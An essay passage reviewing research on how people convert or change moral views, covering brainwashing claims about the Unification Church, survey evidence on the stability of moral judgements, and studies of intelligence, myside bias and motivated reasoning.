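Some psychiatrists and former members of certain groups have argued that these groups use coercive persuasion, or brainwashing, to overcome a person's ability to resist. The idea came from research on prisoners. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed Westerners and Chinese who had been through "thought reform" under the Chinese communists, and published his findings in 1961. The prisoners' captors controlled what they read and whom they met, made them confess repeatedly, and treated every doubt as a fault in the doubter. Few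 of the Westerners remained convinced communists for long after their release.

In *Snapping* (1978), Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman extended the idea to religious groups that did not imprison anyone. They argued that intense group experiences could suddenly change a person's personality, and even damage how the brain handles information. Some recruits' experiences support at least the more modest claim that the groups controlled what newcomers heard. The New York Review of Books describes Chris Edwards, a student who was fond of Kant, Husserl and above all Hegel before he visited a Unification Church camp in California. When he phoned home, a member listened with her ear close to his. He was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group.

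The main test of the brainwashing claim comes from the sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain. *The Making of a Moonie* examines environmental control, deception, "love-bombing" (showering newcomers with affection) and suggestibility as possible explanations for conversion. Of a thousand people whom the group persuaded to attend one of its overnight programmes in 1979, about 900 had no further involvement. About 80 joined for more than a week, and fewer than 40 were still members two years later. Summaries of her figures differ. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, fewer than 25 per cent joined for more than a week and 5 per cent were full-time members a year later. In both versions, the great majority of guests did not join, and most of those who did left within two years.

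Critics of the group have replied that 4 per cent is a lot, since only about 1 per cent of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when he called for converts, and they then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison does suggest that the workshops were effective. But a technique that fails with more than nine people in ten does not overwhelm everyone exposed to it, so the differences between the people who attended must matter a great deal.

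Barker found little sign that the most suggestible workshop guests were the most likely to join. Guests who seemed lonely, aimless or easily led were more likely to decline, or to join and leave soon afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that the workshops succeeded by overpowering weak minds. According to Greil and Rudy, Barker also found several differences in thinking and emotion between members and guests who did not join, and between members and a comparison group with no connection to the church. Galanter found that people who joined had a stronger need for companionship and fewer ties outside the group than those who attended but did not join.

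The evidence for Conway and Siegelman's stronger claims is poor. They and a colleague surveyed 426 former members of 48 groups, but 44 per cent of them had belonged to the Unification Church and 70 per cent had been through deprogramming. In deprogramming, outsiders, often hired by parents, tried to talk a member out of a group and sometimes held the member by force. Deprogrammers usually told members that the group had controlled their minds. Brock Kilbourne, a social psychologist, reanalysed the survey data and said that the data did not support the pair's conclusions. Lee Kirkpatrick then found errors in Kilbourne's statistics and calculated that the harm was slightly greater than Conway and Siegelman had said. But better statistics could not correct for the sample, because the former members who answered the survey were not typical of everyone who had joined.

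The dispute also reached legislatures and courts, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, and some of those involved had a stake in it. Richardson points out in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that the idea of brainwashing suited almost everybody except the groups accused of it. It allowed competing religious leaders to complain of unfair methods, and it relieved converts and their families of responsibility to varying degrees. These interests are a reason to examine the claim carefully, but they do not make it false.

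Some researchers make the narrower claim that brainwashing helps groups keep members more than gain them. Barker's figures count against this as a general account of the Unification Church, since more than half of those who joined for over a week left within two years. The figures do not rule out heavy pressure from the group on the few who stayed. Even in the Chinese prisons, force may have worked partly through ordinary attachment. Lofland and Stark quote the psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied coercive persuasion and found that the most powerful influence on a prisoner was his identification with a cellmate who had already reformed.

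### How much of the work does argument do?

In most of these studies, friendship and need explain more about conversion than argument does. But the researchers mainly studied groups that recruit in person, and people who convert by reading alone are harder to observe. Lofland and his colleague Norman Skonovd later distinguished six patterns of conversion. In the intellectual pattern, people investigate a doctrine privately, often through books, and may believe it before they have met many believers.

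Augustine and Leah Libresco could both name the arguments that had moved them, but neither changed their mind alone. Libresco was talking to a Christian friend at the time, and Augustine says he first warmed to the bishop of Milan because the bishop was kind to him. Interviews with eight young Dutch converts to Orthodox Christianity suggest a similar mixture of influences, since the internet and crises in their lives were both crucial to their conversions.

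Personal motives can also make someone willing to study. In a study De Cruz mentions, several French converts to Islam thought that regular prayer and fasting would make them more disciplined. They might well have been right about that without having any evidence that Islam is true.

In a post on Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan, a self-described serial apostate, concludes that most people never change their minds about anything important, and that most of those who do change them irrationally. He thinks a reasonable person would leave a plausible view after noticing a telling but not obvious flaw, raising it with the ablest people who held the view, and finding that none of them had a good answer. He says he seldom hears stories like this. Many apostates talk about falling out with their fellow believers. Others say they believed something silly, noticed an obvious problem, ignored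 it for a while and finally stopped believing.

One of Caplan's readers objected that the second kind of story describes a rational change. If a belief was absurd, it was reasonable to give it up, and the mistake was holding it at all. The objection seems right, but a person who believed something silly for ten years has learned that she can miss an obvious problem for that long, and she may be missing another one now. Caplan's evidence is also only his impression of the stories he has heard. People often shorten their reasons in conversation, and someone who spent months reading may say only that she "finally woke up".

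### When friends supply reasons

A social cause and a good reason can both contribute to the same conversion. Suppose one of Ruth's prosecutor friends takes her to a trial, where a murder victim's family speaks, and later gives her a book containing the best philosophical defence of retribution. Without the friendship she would not have gone to the trial or read the book, but she might still have changed her mind because of what she heard and read. People learn most of what they know this way. A student might choose biology to be with a friend, for example, and nobody thinks less of her belief in evolution because of that.

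De Cruz adds that giving extra weight to what friends say can be sensible. People who wish us well are less likely to deceive us, and a friend who has converted may have noticed something we missed. But sincere friends can be wrong, as Miss Lee's followers were about 1967. Affection can also begin with a deception. Lofland and Stark report that the group found recruits mainly by attending other religious gatherings while pretending to be seekers.

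To tell the two cases apart, we can ask what Ruth would have believed if her friends had been just as kind but had held a different view. If she would have become a pacifist among equally charming pacifists, or would have found the arguments for retribution weak when she heard them from people she disliked, the friendship did more than expose her to arguments. If she would have rejected bad arguments from the same friends, exposing her to arguments was mainly what it did. We can't test this for any one person, but Lofland and Stark came close to an answer for the people they studied. They thought that the group offered recruits few advantages, if any, over other unusual religions, and that it won them because its members were "on the scene" and made friends with them. Elmer might therefore have joined a different religion if its missionary had arrived first. Whether a convert who learns this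 about herself should give up her new belief is a separate, philosophical question.

### Which of these causes could reasoning ability block?

Most of the causes in Lofland and Stark's model are circumstances, and there is little reason to expect good reasoning to prevent them. Able people can be lonely or disappointed, and they may suffer more from frustrated ambition if they expected more. They also go through plenty of turning points. In the original study, many of these involved education, such as failing an exam or finishing a degree with no clear plan. A student who moves to a distant university leaves old friends behind just as she meets new ones.

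Education might have kept some people out of Miss Lee's group by giving them other ways to understand their problems. Lofland and Stark were surprised by how little the converts they studied knew about psychiatric and political explanations. But a person who knows about politics can convert to a political movement, as Arthur Koestler did, so such knowledge may change which outlook someone adopts without making conversion less likely. Curiosity could even increase the risk, because people who enjoy ideas come across more of them.

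Reasoning ability is most likely to help when a person is deciding whether the doctrine is true, because a careful reasoner should be better at noticing contradictions and evasive answers. But the people Lofland and Stark observed usually made this decision after they had become attached to members, and they heard most of the answers from believers. Lester could see gaps in the doctrine, and he used his intelligence to help fill them. It might have served him better if he had kept a few friends who disagreed with the group.

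How much ability helps also depends on whether events can test the doctrine. In 1963 a cautious recruit could have noticed that Miss Lee's followers were making a prediction and waited four years to see whether it came true, but no event would settle for Ruth whether murderers deserve to die.

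## How often, and how far, do adults' moral views change?

Adults often change their answers to hard moral questions within a week, but they seldom change their moral outlook permanently. Researchers learn this by asking the same people the same questions more than once. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in rich Western countries, and very little of it is about converts specifically.

### The same dilemma a week later

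Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, gives the full wording of several of them. In one, called Gas, a visitor to a chemical plant sees poisonous gas leaking into a room with five workers, who cannot get out in time. She can push a switch that sends the gas into a smaller room, where it will kill one worker instead. Participants rated whether she should push it from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for neither.

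The correlation between the two sets of ratings measures how well people kept their places relative to one another. It would be 1 if the first ratings predicted the second perfectly, and 0 if they did not help predict the second. On average it was .66. But a correlation cannot show how many people changed their minds, since it would still be 1 if everybody moved two points in the same direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore also counted how many ratings changed, and how many crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

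| Dilemma | Correlation | Ratings that moved | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | .55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge: push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant: kill a patient during surgery to give five others his organs | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| All six | .66 | 49% | 14% |

Five per cent of participants gave the same six ratings both times. Just over half reversed at least one judgement, but only about one in twenty reversed three or more. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, so the reversals were not mostly small steps from 3 to 5.

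In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) had already found the same correlation, .66, when adults gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. They called their participants highly consistent, but they had averaged each person's answers before comparing the two sessions, which hides reversals that cancel out. Someone who approves of flipping the switch but not of pushing the man one week, and the reverse the next, has the same average both times. In both studies, people who leaned towards sacrificing one to save five usually kept leaning that way, though a person's verdict on a particular case is much less dependable.

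Other tests of moral judgement do not clearly show that people waver less over ordinary moral questions than over these far-fetched dilemmas. The best-known questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general moral statements. Repeated measurements with it correlated at between .68 and .82 in one study and between .46 and .75 in another.

### Did people change for reasons?

Someone who reconsiders and finds a better argument has good reason to change her answer. To look for signs of this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round, again about a week later. They reasoned that a change made for a reason should last, but people who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third.

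This is weaker evidence against people having had reasons for changing their views than it first appears. About 12 per cent of judgements crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds, so by a rough calculation, perhaps a third of the judgements that had crossed once crossed back. The others stayed on their new side or moved to the midpoint, and some of the people who made them may have had lasting reasons.

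The participants also took tests of how much they reflect, including the bat-and-ball problem, and reported how open they were to opposing evidence. If most of the changes had come from reasoning, reflective and open-minded people should have changed more often. Scores on these measures did not predict whether ratings moved, and they predicted reversals only weakly and inconsistently. Finally, 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals. People are not very good at reporting why they changed their minds, so this last result proves little by itself. Still, the three results together make it unlikely that most of the changes came from better arguments.

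Some of the reversals may not have been changes of mind. People filling in an online survey for a dollar may misread a question or click carelessly, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that their figures could exaggerate how much people waver in real life. Of every hundred people who judged a dilemma twice, fourteen contradicted themselves. If those reversals were genuine and each dilemma has a right answer, at least fourteen of the two hundred judgements, or 7 per cent, were wrong. The true share could be far higher, because this minimum excludes people who gave the same wrong answer twice.

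### Changes that last

To find out whether people change for good, researchers need at least three rounds of questions over several years. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. They compared two accounts of how a person comes to give an answer:

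- Active updating: *yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ*. A person starts from her previous answer, *yₜ₋₁*, and adds whatever has influenced her since, *vₜ*. The result becomes her starting point next time, so changes last.
- Settled dispositions: *yₜ = U + vₜ*. A person has a fixed baseline, *U*, and passing influences move her answer away from it only for a while.

The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, their second answer is the best guide to their third, and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good guides, because each is the baseline plus noise. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the second answer should get, relative to the first, in predicting the third. A weight of .5 means settled dispositions, and values nearer 1 mean more updating. For most questions the estimate fell between .5 and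 .6, and for about 40 per cent of them there was no evidence of updating.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about half of them, 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, about 18 people, as the number who changed for good, which is less than 1 per cent of the sample.

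That subtraction gives too low a figure, because some of the 129 would also have changed for good. If *L* people changed for good and half of the remaining 257 − *L* kept the new answer by chance, then *L* + (257 − *L*)/2 = 147, which makes *L* 37, or 1.6 per cent. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1 per cent for most questions and below 5 per cent for all of them. Even if those limits were doubled in the same way, to 2 and 10 per cent, lasting change would be uncommon.

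Lasting change is more common over a lifetime. The first two interviews were two years apart, and if 1.6 per cent of people changed their answer for good in every two-year period, about 28 per cent would do so at least once in forty years. The real figure is probably lower, since the same few people may account for many of the changes. Even these 28 per cent would have changed their answer to only one question, which is much less than a conversion.

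On some questions, including how liberal or conservative people considered themselves, only respondents aged thirty or under showed signs of updating their views. Views were generally stable, but answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, during years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Views on legalising marijuana were shifting nationally too, but individuals changed their minds much less than they did on gay rights, and the shift seems to have come mainly from younger people replacing older ones.

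A society can reverse a moral judgement without many of its members converting. In a 1972 survey, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. We cannot tell from these figures alone how many supporters changed their minds and how many died still supporting the law.

Slow change is hard to detect over four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that had followed people for up to 36 years, and found that most of 428 measures fitted a model in which individuals drift steadily in one direction or another. The drift was small, so this finding conflicts with Kiley and Vaisey less than it first appears. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put it at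 about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, roughly enough to move someone from the median to the 53rd percentile. In their analysis of 609 questions from five countries, lasting change within people typically accounted for 3 to 8 per cent of all the variation in answers, and stable differences between people for 55 to 70 per cent. Most of the rest was fluctuation or error. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were among the most stable.

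Averages like these could hide a few drastic changes. If one person in a hundred moved by three standard deviations and nobody else moved at all, the average movement would be only 0.03 standard deviations. The surveys show that converts must be a small minority, but their changes could still have been large.

### College and recession

Many people go to college at an age when their views may still be unsettled. *College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a survey that followed 3,370 American teenagers from 2002 until they were between 23 and 29. Those who took a bachelor's degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences ended up caring less about loyalty, authority and purity than similar people who never went to college. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations, and 0.42 for those who went on to graduate study. After such a bachelor's degree, a student who would otherwise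 have scored at the median would be at about the 37th percentile. Concern for care and fairness hardly differed.

This difference is about twice as large as the one associated with a comparable difference in teenage religiosity, but it is much too small to count as a conversion. It may not all be due to college, because the survey measured concern for loyalty, authority and purity only in the last round. Broćić and Miles had to allow for earlier differences by using other information, such as the students' religion and their parents' politics. They had better data on relativism, which the survey measured three times. College made students more willing to say that morality should adapt as the world changes, but less willing to say that there are no definite rights and wrongs. So the students tended to become surer that there are moral truths, even as they changed their minds about what those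 truths are.

After college, graduates seem to change their views less than other people do. Edelmann and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to questions from the General Social Survey. On more than 80 per cent of the questions, lasting change played a smaller part in graduates' answers. Graduates may have thought their views through by then, or they may have stopped listening, and the survey does not show which.

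Large social events might change many people's moral views at once. Chang, Chiang and Wang (2025), in *Under renovation*, counted moral words in 459 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2012, a period that includes the worst of the financial crisis. In months when American unemployment rose faster, the use of general moral words such as "moral" rose and fell more closely with the use of words about authority, and less closely with the use of words about fairness. When unemployment fell, the pattern reversed. Chang and colleagues conclude that people redefine morality to suit their society's needs. But their data are monthly totals, and the posts in 2007 and 2012 may have come from different people, so the shift does not show that any individual's views changed. The finding about fairness was also weaker under a different statistical model. Even if they are right, views that reverse when the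 economy recovers are closer to wavering than to conversion.

### Before and after a religious conversion

Religious converts are the only converts researchers have followed in any number from before the change until after it. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo reviewed the earlier research in 1999 and concluded that conversion has little effect on basic personality traits, such as how outgoing or anxious a person is, but can profoundly change a person's goals, values, attitudes and sense of identity.

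Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, used eleven rounds of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, of whom 181 converted to Christianity and 450 left it. As their conversion approached, converts prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. This fits Lofland and Stark's observation that people often take part before they believe. Changes in personality were small, with converts becoming slightly less agreeable and less emotionally stable. Neither group became happier or unhappier.

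In *Religion and the Development of Character*, Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues (2020) found some change in traits after conversion and before deconversion in a sample of 31,604 New Zealanders.

A study of Chinese adults, described by PsyPost, comes closer to measuring moral change. Of 455 people who were not Christians in 2009, 46 had converted to Christianity by 2012. The converts came to value honesty, helpfulness and forgiveness more, and their anxiety and stress fell. Neither personality nor values at the start predicted who would convert. Most people who are not Christians already approve of honesty, so valuing it more is a moral shift but not a reversal. Leaving a religion is not simply the same process backwards, according to the British Psychological Society's account of research on former believers. Some of them became less anxious, while others did not.

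Conversion rates also differed greatly between the two surveys. One in ten of the Chinese non-Christians converted within three years, but fewer than one in a hundred of the Dutch sample did over a longer period. The Dutch rate is low partly because many in the sample were already Christians and could not convert to Christianity. Even so, the difference is a reason not to quote a single conversion rate for adults in general.

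### Wavering, converting and being wrong

Someone who wavers gives different answers to a hard case on different days, while her general outlook stays the same. A convert acquires a new outlook and keeps it, at least for some years. Wavering is common and conversion appears to be rare, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. If Ruth had sometimes hesitated at thirty over the execution of a mass murderer, nobody could have inferred from this wavering that she would be defending executions in public by thirty-five.

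The surveys probably miss some conversions. They cover a limited range of subjects, and a person who devotes her life to a group like Miss Lee's may stop answering questionnaires. But a conversion as thorough as Ruth's should produce lasting changes in several answers at once, and even a single answer rarely changes permanently.

Because conversion is rare, the argument for self-distrust is weaker for people who have not converted. If one person in a hundred converts in a given decade, and half of those converts are wrong, the chance of converting to a mistaken view in that decade is one in two hundred. Ruth has already converted, so this low chance should not reassure her. She needs to know what proportion of converts are wrong, and that proportion could be high even if few people convert.

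Stability also doesn't show that a view is true. An American who supported laws against interracial marriage from 1972 until his death would have looked consistent in any survey. If Ruth and Daniel had disagreed all their lives without either converting, whichever of them was wrong would have had no change of mind to look back on and question.

The findings about settled dispositions may give even people who never convert a reason for doubt. Many of the views that showed no lasting change in adults, including many on race, gender and civil liberties, probably formed before age eighteen. An adult who has held such a view all her life may have excellent arguments for it, but she probably held it before she heard most of them.

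## Does reasoning ability protect against error and drastic change?

Reasoning ability protects people from many errors, but it does not seem to make them fairer to views they dislike. Some researchers have argued that skilled reasoners are more biased about politics than other people are. Most attempts to replicate the best-known experiment behind that claim have failed, though the dispute continues. Almost all of this research concerns how people judge arguments, figures and news reports, so it is only indirect evidence about conversion.

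### Intelligence and myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably because they support a view one already holds. The psychologist David Perkins reported in 1985 that more intelligent people could think of more arguments about a disputed question but were not much better than others at thinking of arguments against their own position. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review later experiments and conclude that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with intelligence.

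In one of these experiments, Stanovich and West told some participants that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent of them thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read that the Ford Explorer was just as dangerous to Germans, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. (The figure was real, but it described the Explorer.) The danger was the same in both versions, so the 27-point gap must have come from whose car it was and whose roads it was on. The gap was as wide among participants of above-average intelligence as among the rest.

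Stanovich and West found a similar result for beliefs that people already held. For example, smokers were less willing than non-smokers to admit that second-hand smoke is harmful, and George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. They found biases of this kind on fifteen issues, and the bias was not smaller among the more able participants on any of them.

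Intelligence does help when the experimenter asks people to set their beliefs aside. For example, if everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, then cigarettes are good for their health. The conclusion is false but the inference is valid, and more intelligent people are better at recognising this if the instructions warn them to judge only the logic. Stanovich and colleagues infer that more intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside once they know they should, but no quicker to realise that they should. People rarely get such a warning outside a courtroom, and nobody told Ruth to set aside her new friends' opinions before she read the philosophers who defend retribution.

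Most participants in these experiments were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general public, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But several of the correlations were zero, which is surprising even in a sample of students.

More importantly, though, someone can be as biased as others and still make fewer mistakes. Paul Klaczynski, another psychologist, asked people to criticise badly designed experiments. Those with greater verbal ability reasoned better whether or not they liked an experiment's conclusion, but they were just as inclined as others to judge an experiment more harshly when they disliked its conclusion. Suppose an average reader spots 30 per cent of the faults in studies whose conclusions she likes and 50 per cent in studies whose conclusions she dislikes, while an able reader spots 60 and 80 per cent. Both are biased by 20 percentage points,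 but the able reader misses far fewer faults.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion the person wants to reach. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, suspected that skilled reasoners would be better at it than other people. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and asked them to interpret the results of an invented experiment. Some of them read about a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had given the cream to one group of patients and not to another, and had counted how many in each group got better or worse:

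| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. Patients did better without the cream. McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* compares the rates of improvement. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (75 per cent) got better, compared with 107 (84 per cent) of the 128 who did not use it. The cream can appear to work because about three times as many of its users got better as got worse, and because more people improved with it than without it. But rashes often clear up on their own, and many more patients used the cream than went without it.

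Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both tempting shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. Across all versions of the problem, 59 per cent of participants got it wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Numeracy helped with the skin cream problem, but mainly at the top of the scale. Among people who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, three-quarters got the skin cream problem right, compared with just under half of everyone who had answered at least four correctly.

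Other participants saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows now stood for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns for cities where crime had gone down or up. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer was either that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban or that it was more likely to rise there. Liberal Democrats would presumably prefer the first answer, and conservative Republicans the second.

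In this version, numeracy helped people much more when they would like the right answer. The table gives the estimated advantage, in percentage points, of someone who answered seven numeracy questions correctly over someone who answered three, with the margin of error in brackets:

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

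As a result, politics made more difference among people who were good with numbers. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not, while the gap for less numerate partisans was 25 points. On the skin cream question, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

Kahan thinks that people stop working on a problem when the quick answer suits them. A Republican who glances at the table and thinks the ban increased crime has no reason to look again. If the ban seems to have reduced crime, he looks for a mistake, and if he is good with numbers he finds it. A less numerate Republican wants to find the mistake just as much but can't. Kahan adds that this behaviour makes sense for the individual, because one voter's opinion about gun bans has no effect on crime, but his friends might stop trusting him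 if he held an opinion they detest.

The experiment is weaker evidence that skill stops helping than the two gaps suggest. The difference between 45 and 25 is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4. The margins in the right-hand column are also wide, and numeracy may have raised Democrats' chance of finding unwelcome answers by as much as 31 points. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the numerate participants were more accurate than the others as well as more biased. On average across the two columns, high numeracy improved a Democrat's chance of finding the right answer by more than 20 points and a Republican's by 12.

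### Repeating the experiment

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters objected that some early failed replications used small samples that did not represent the American public. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed this objection by testing 2,355 people from a panel that represents American adults. They first checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. They kept the numbers in the table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and higher taxes.

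Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics, so politics affected their reasoning. But numeracy helped them about equally whether the answer was welcome (0.111 on the scale Stagnaro and colleagues used) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the result leaned the opposite way from his. Politics made a 19-point difference among the less numerate half of participants and only a 2-point difference among the more numerate half.

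Taxation was the only topic on which the pattern looked like Kahan's, but the result was not statistically significant. Even if numeracy made no difference to bias on any of the five topics, at least one would show a pattern that strong about 30 per cent of the time.

The political gap might have an innocent explanation. A nurse whose thermometer shows a temperature of 45 degrees checks the thermometer, and a person with good grounds for believing that gun bans work may similarly look harder at a study that contradicts her. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore also controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic, which reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had their own effect of about 6 points, and numeracy did not increase that effect either.

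Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce Kahan's result. One succeeded, in Australia, six failed and three had mixed results. The largest attempt that they or others describe in detail is a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), which they class as mixed. In preregistration, researchers commit to a method of analysis in advance, which makes it harder for them to pick a flattering one afterwards. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* that Persson's team tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of politics.

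Yu and Opfer repeated the experiment with 1,000 American adults and also failed to reproduce the result when they sorted participants by politics. In an unplanned analysis, they sorted participants by what they had believed about guns or the skin cream before seeing the data. This time, numeracy helped more when the data agreed with the participant's prior belief. Because this also happened with the skin cream, which has nothing to do with party loyalty, Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate people were protecting their prior beliefs and not their political identity.

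However, more numerate participants did worse than others whenever the right answer was that the rash or the crime rate was likely to decrease, and much better when the right answer was that the rash was likely to increase. Neither Kahan's theory nor its rivals predict this unplanned result, so it needs repeating before it can count for much.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Many partisans who miss an unwelcome answer are apparently willing to accept it when they can see it, but not to do the arithmetic needed to reach it. This is fairly encouraging for disputes about figures,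 but moral disputes, such as whether murderers deserve to die, have no calculated answer to show people.

### Reflection and the news

Numeracy is only one kind of reasoning ability, and another kind might still make partisans more biased. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) studied reflection, the habit that the bat-and-ball problem tests. They had 504 people in Britain rate nearly 5,000 news messages between them. Participants favoured messages that suited their views, on political and other topics. Reflection had little or no connection with this bias. If more reflective people differed at all on political topics, they were more likely to be slightly less biased than slightly more biased. A test of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, gave no clear result.

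An earlier summary of the same research, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), put the point more strongly, giving odds of 20 to 1 that reflection went with less bias on political topics rather than more. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, because those odds concern the direction of the relationship and not its size. We can be fairly sure of the direction even if the difference is too small to matter much.

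The main recent evidence for Kahan's view comes from *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), which combines data from earlier research with two new experiments, one in the United States and one in Greece. It distinguishes hard news, which is about policy, from soft news, such as sensational or human-interest stories. More reflective participants were more politically biased about hard news but not about soft news. In the combined data, they were also better at telling true stories from false ones for both kinds of news, but the new experiments did not consistently confirm this.

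If this is right, it might explain some of the conflict between earlier results, because researchers who mostly used soft stories would have missed the bias. It does not explain why Stagnaro and colleagues found no such pattern, since all five of their topics concerned policy. The type of task may matter as well. A skilled person can calculate the right answer from a table, but someone judging a report about a new policy has to decide whom to believe, and can use what she knows about politics to support the answer she prefers. Moral disputes look more like judging the report than reading the table, so the 2025 finding deserves some weight despite the failed replications.

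### Ability and extreme views

A person can have extreme views without being biased, and most people who worry about clever people going wrong have something closer to extreme views in mind. Chien-An Lin and Timothy Bates compared cognitive ability with economic opinions in two preregistered British studies of 700 people each, and in a survey that followed a further 11,563. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive ability predicts economic extremism*, reports that more able people held views further from the centre, whichever side of it they were on. Earlier research had linked ability weakly to conservative economic views, but results varied widely between studies.

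The relationship was weak in at least some of Lin and Bates's analyses. They report one coefficient of 0.12, which would mean that ability accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the differences in how extreme people's views are. They also measured extremity as distance from the prevailing views of the time, which is not the same as error. A European who supported votes for women in 1800 was an extremist by this measure. Marginal Revolution suggests that the relationship exists because extreme economic views are complicated, so smarter people are more likely to pick them up and understand them, whether or not the views are correct.

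Conspiracy theories are also extreme views, but less able people are more likely to believe them. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, accept that this finding is robust but think it partly reflects which theories researchers ask about. Most questionnaires use theories that are almost certainly false, so people who agree with almost any strange claim score highly.

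To test this, Imhoff and two colleagues invented conspiracy theories and had volunteers rate how plausible they were. In one that the volunteers found plausible, a shadowy organisation used artificial intelligence to influence elections. In one they found implausible, the government of an imaginary country staged a terrorist attack on a railway station to stay in power. Less reflective people were more likely to believe the implausible theories, but reflection made no difference to belief in the plausible ones.

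The invented theories could have differed in other ways, so the team ran a second experiment in which everyone considered the same explanations of an event, including a conspiracy. Some then received evidence for the conspiracy and others evidence for a different explanation. People who described their thinking as less rational were more likely to believe in the conspiracy when the evidence supported a different explanation, but thinking style made no difference when the evidence supported the conspiracy.

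So the findings about economics and those about conspiracies do not conflict. Able people seem better at rejecting claims that the evidence contradicts, but no more suspicious than others of an unusual claim that looks well supported. Intelligent converts usually have what look like good reasons for their new views. Augustine was attracted to the Manichaeans because they promised him reasons, and he would probably have rejected a sect that asked him to take its claims on trust.

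### Following ideas to their conclusions

Phil Goetz suggests why intelligence could make drastic change more likely. In *Reason as Memetic Immune Disorder* (2009), a LessWrong essay, he argues that every culture passes on some ideas that would be dangerous if people acted on them consistently, along with habits of ignoring those ideas or explaining them away. People who grow up in a religion, for instance, learn which of its commands nobody expects them to obey. A new convert hasn't learned this and may try to obey them all. Goetz thinks learning to reason can have a similar effect on people who grew up with an idea, because they stop tolerating the inconsistency that kept them from acting on it.

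Suppose Ruth comes to believe that offenders should suffer in proportion to what they did. This seems to imply that the state should torture torturers. Most people who accept her principle never consider this implication, or say vaguely that it goes too far. A skilled reasoner is more likely to notice it and to be bothered by the vague reply, and she may end up defending torture.

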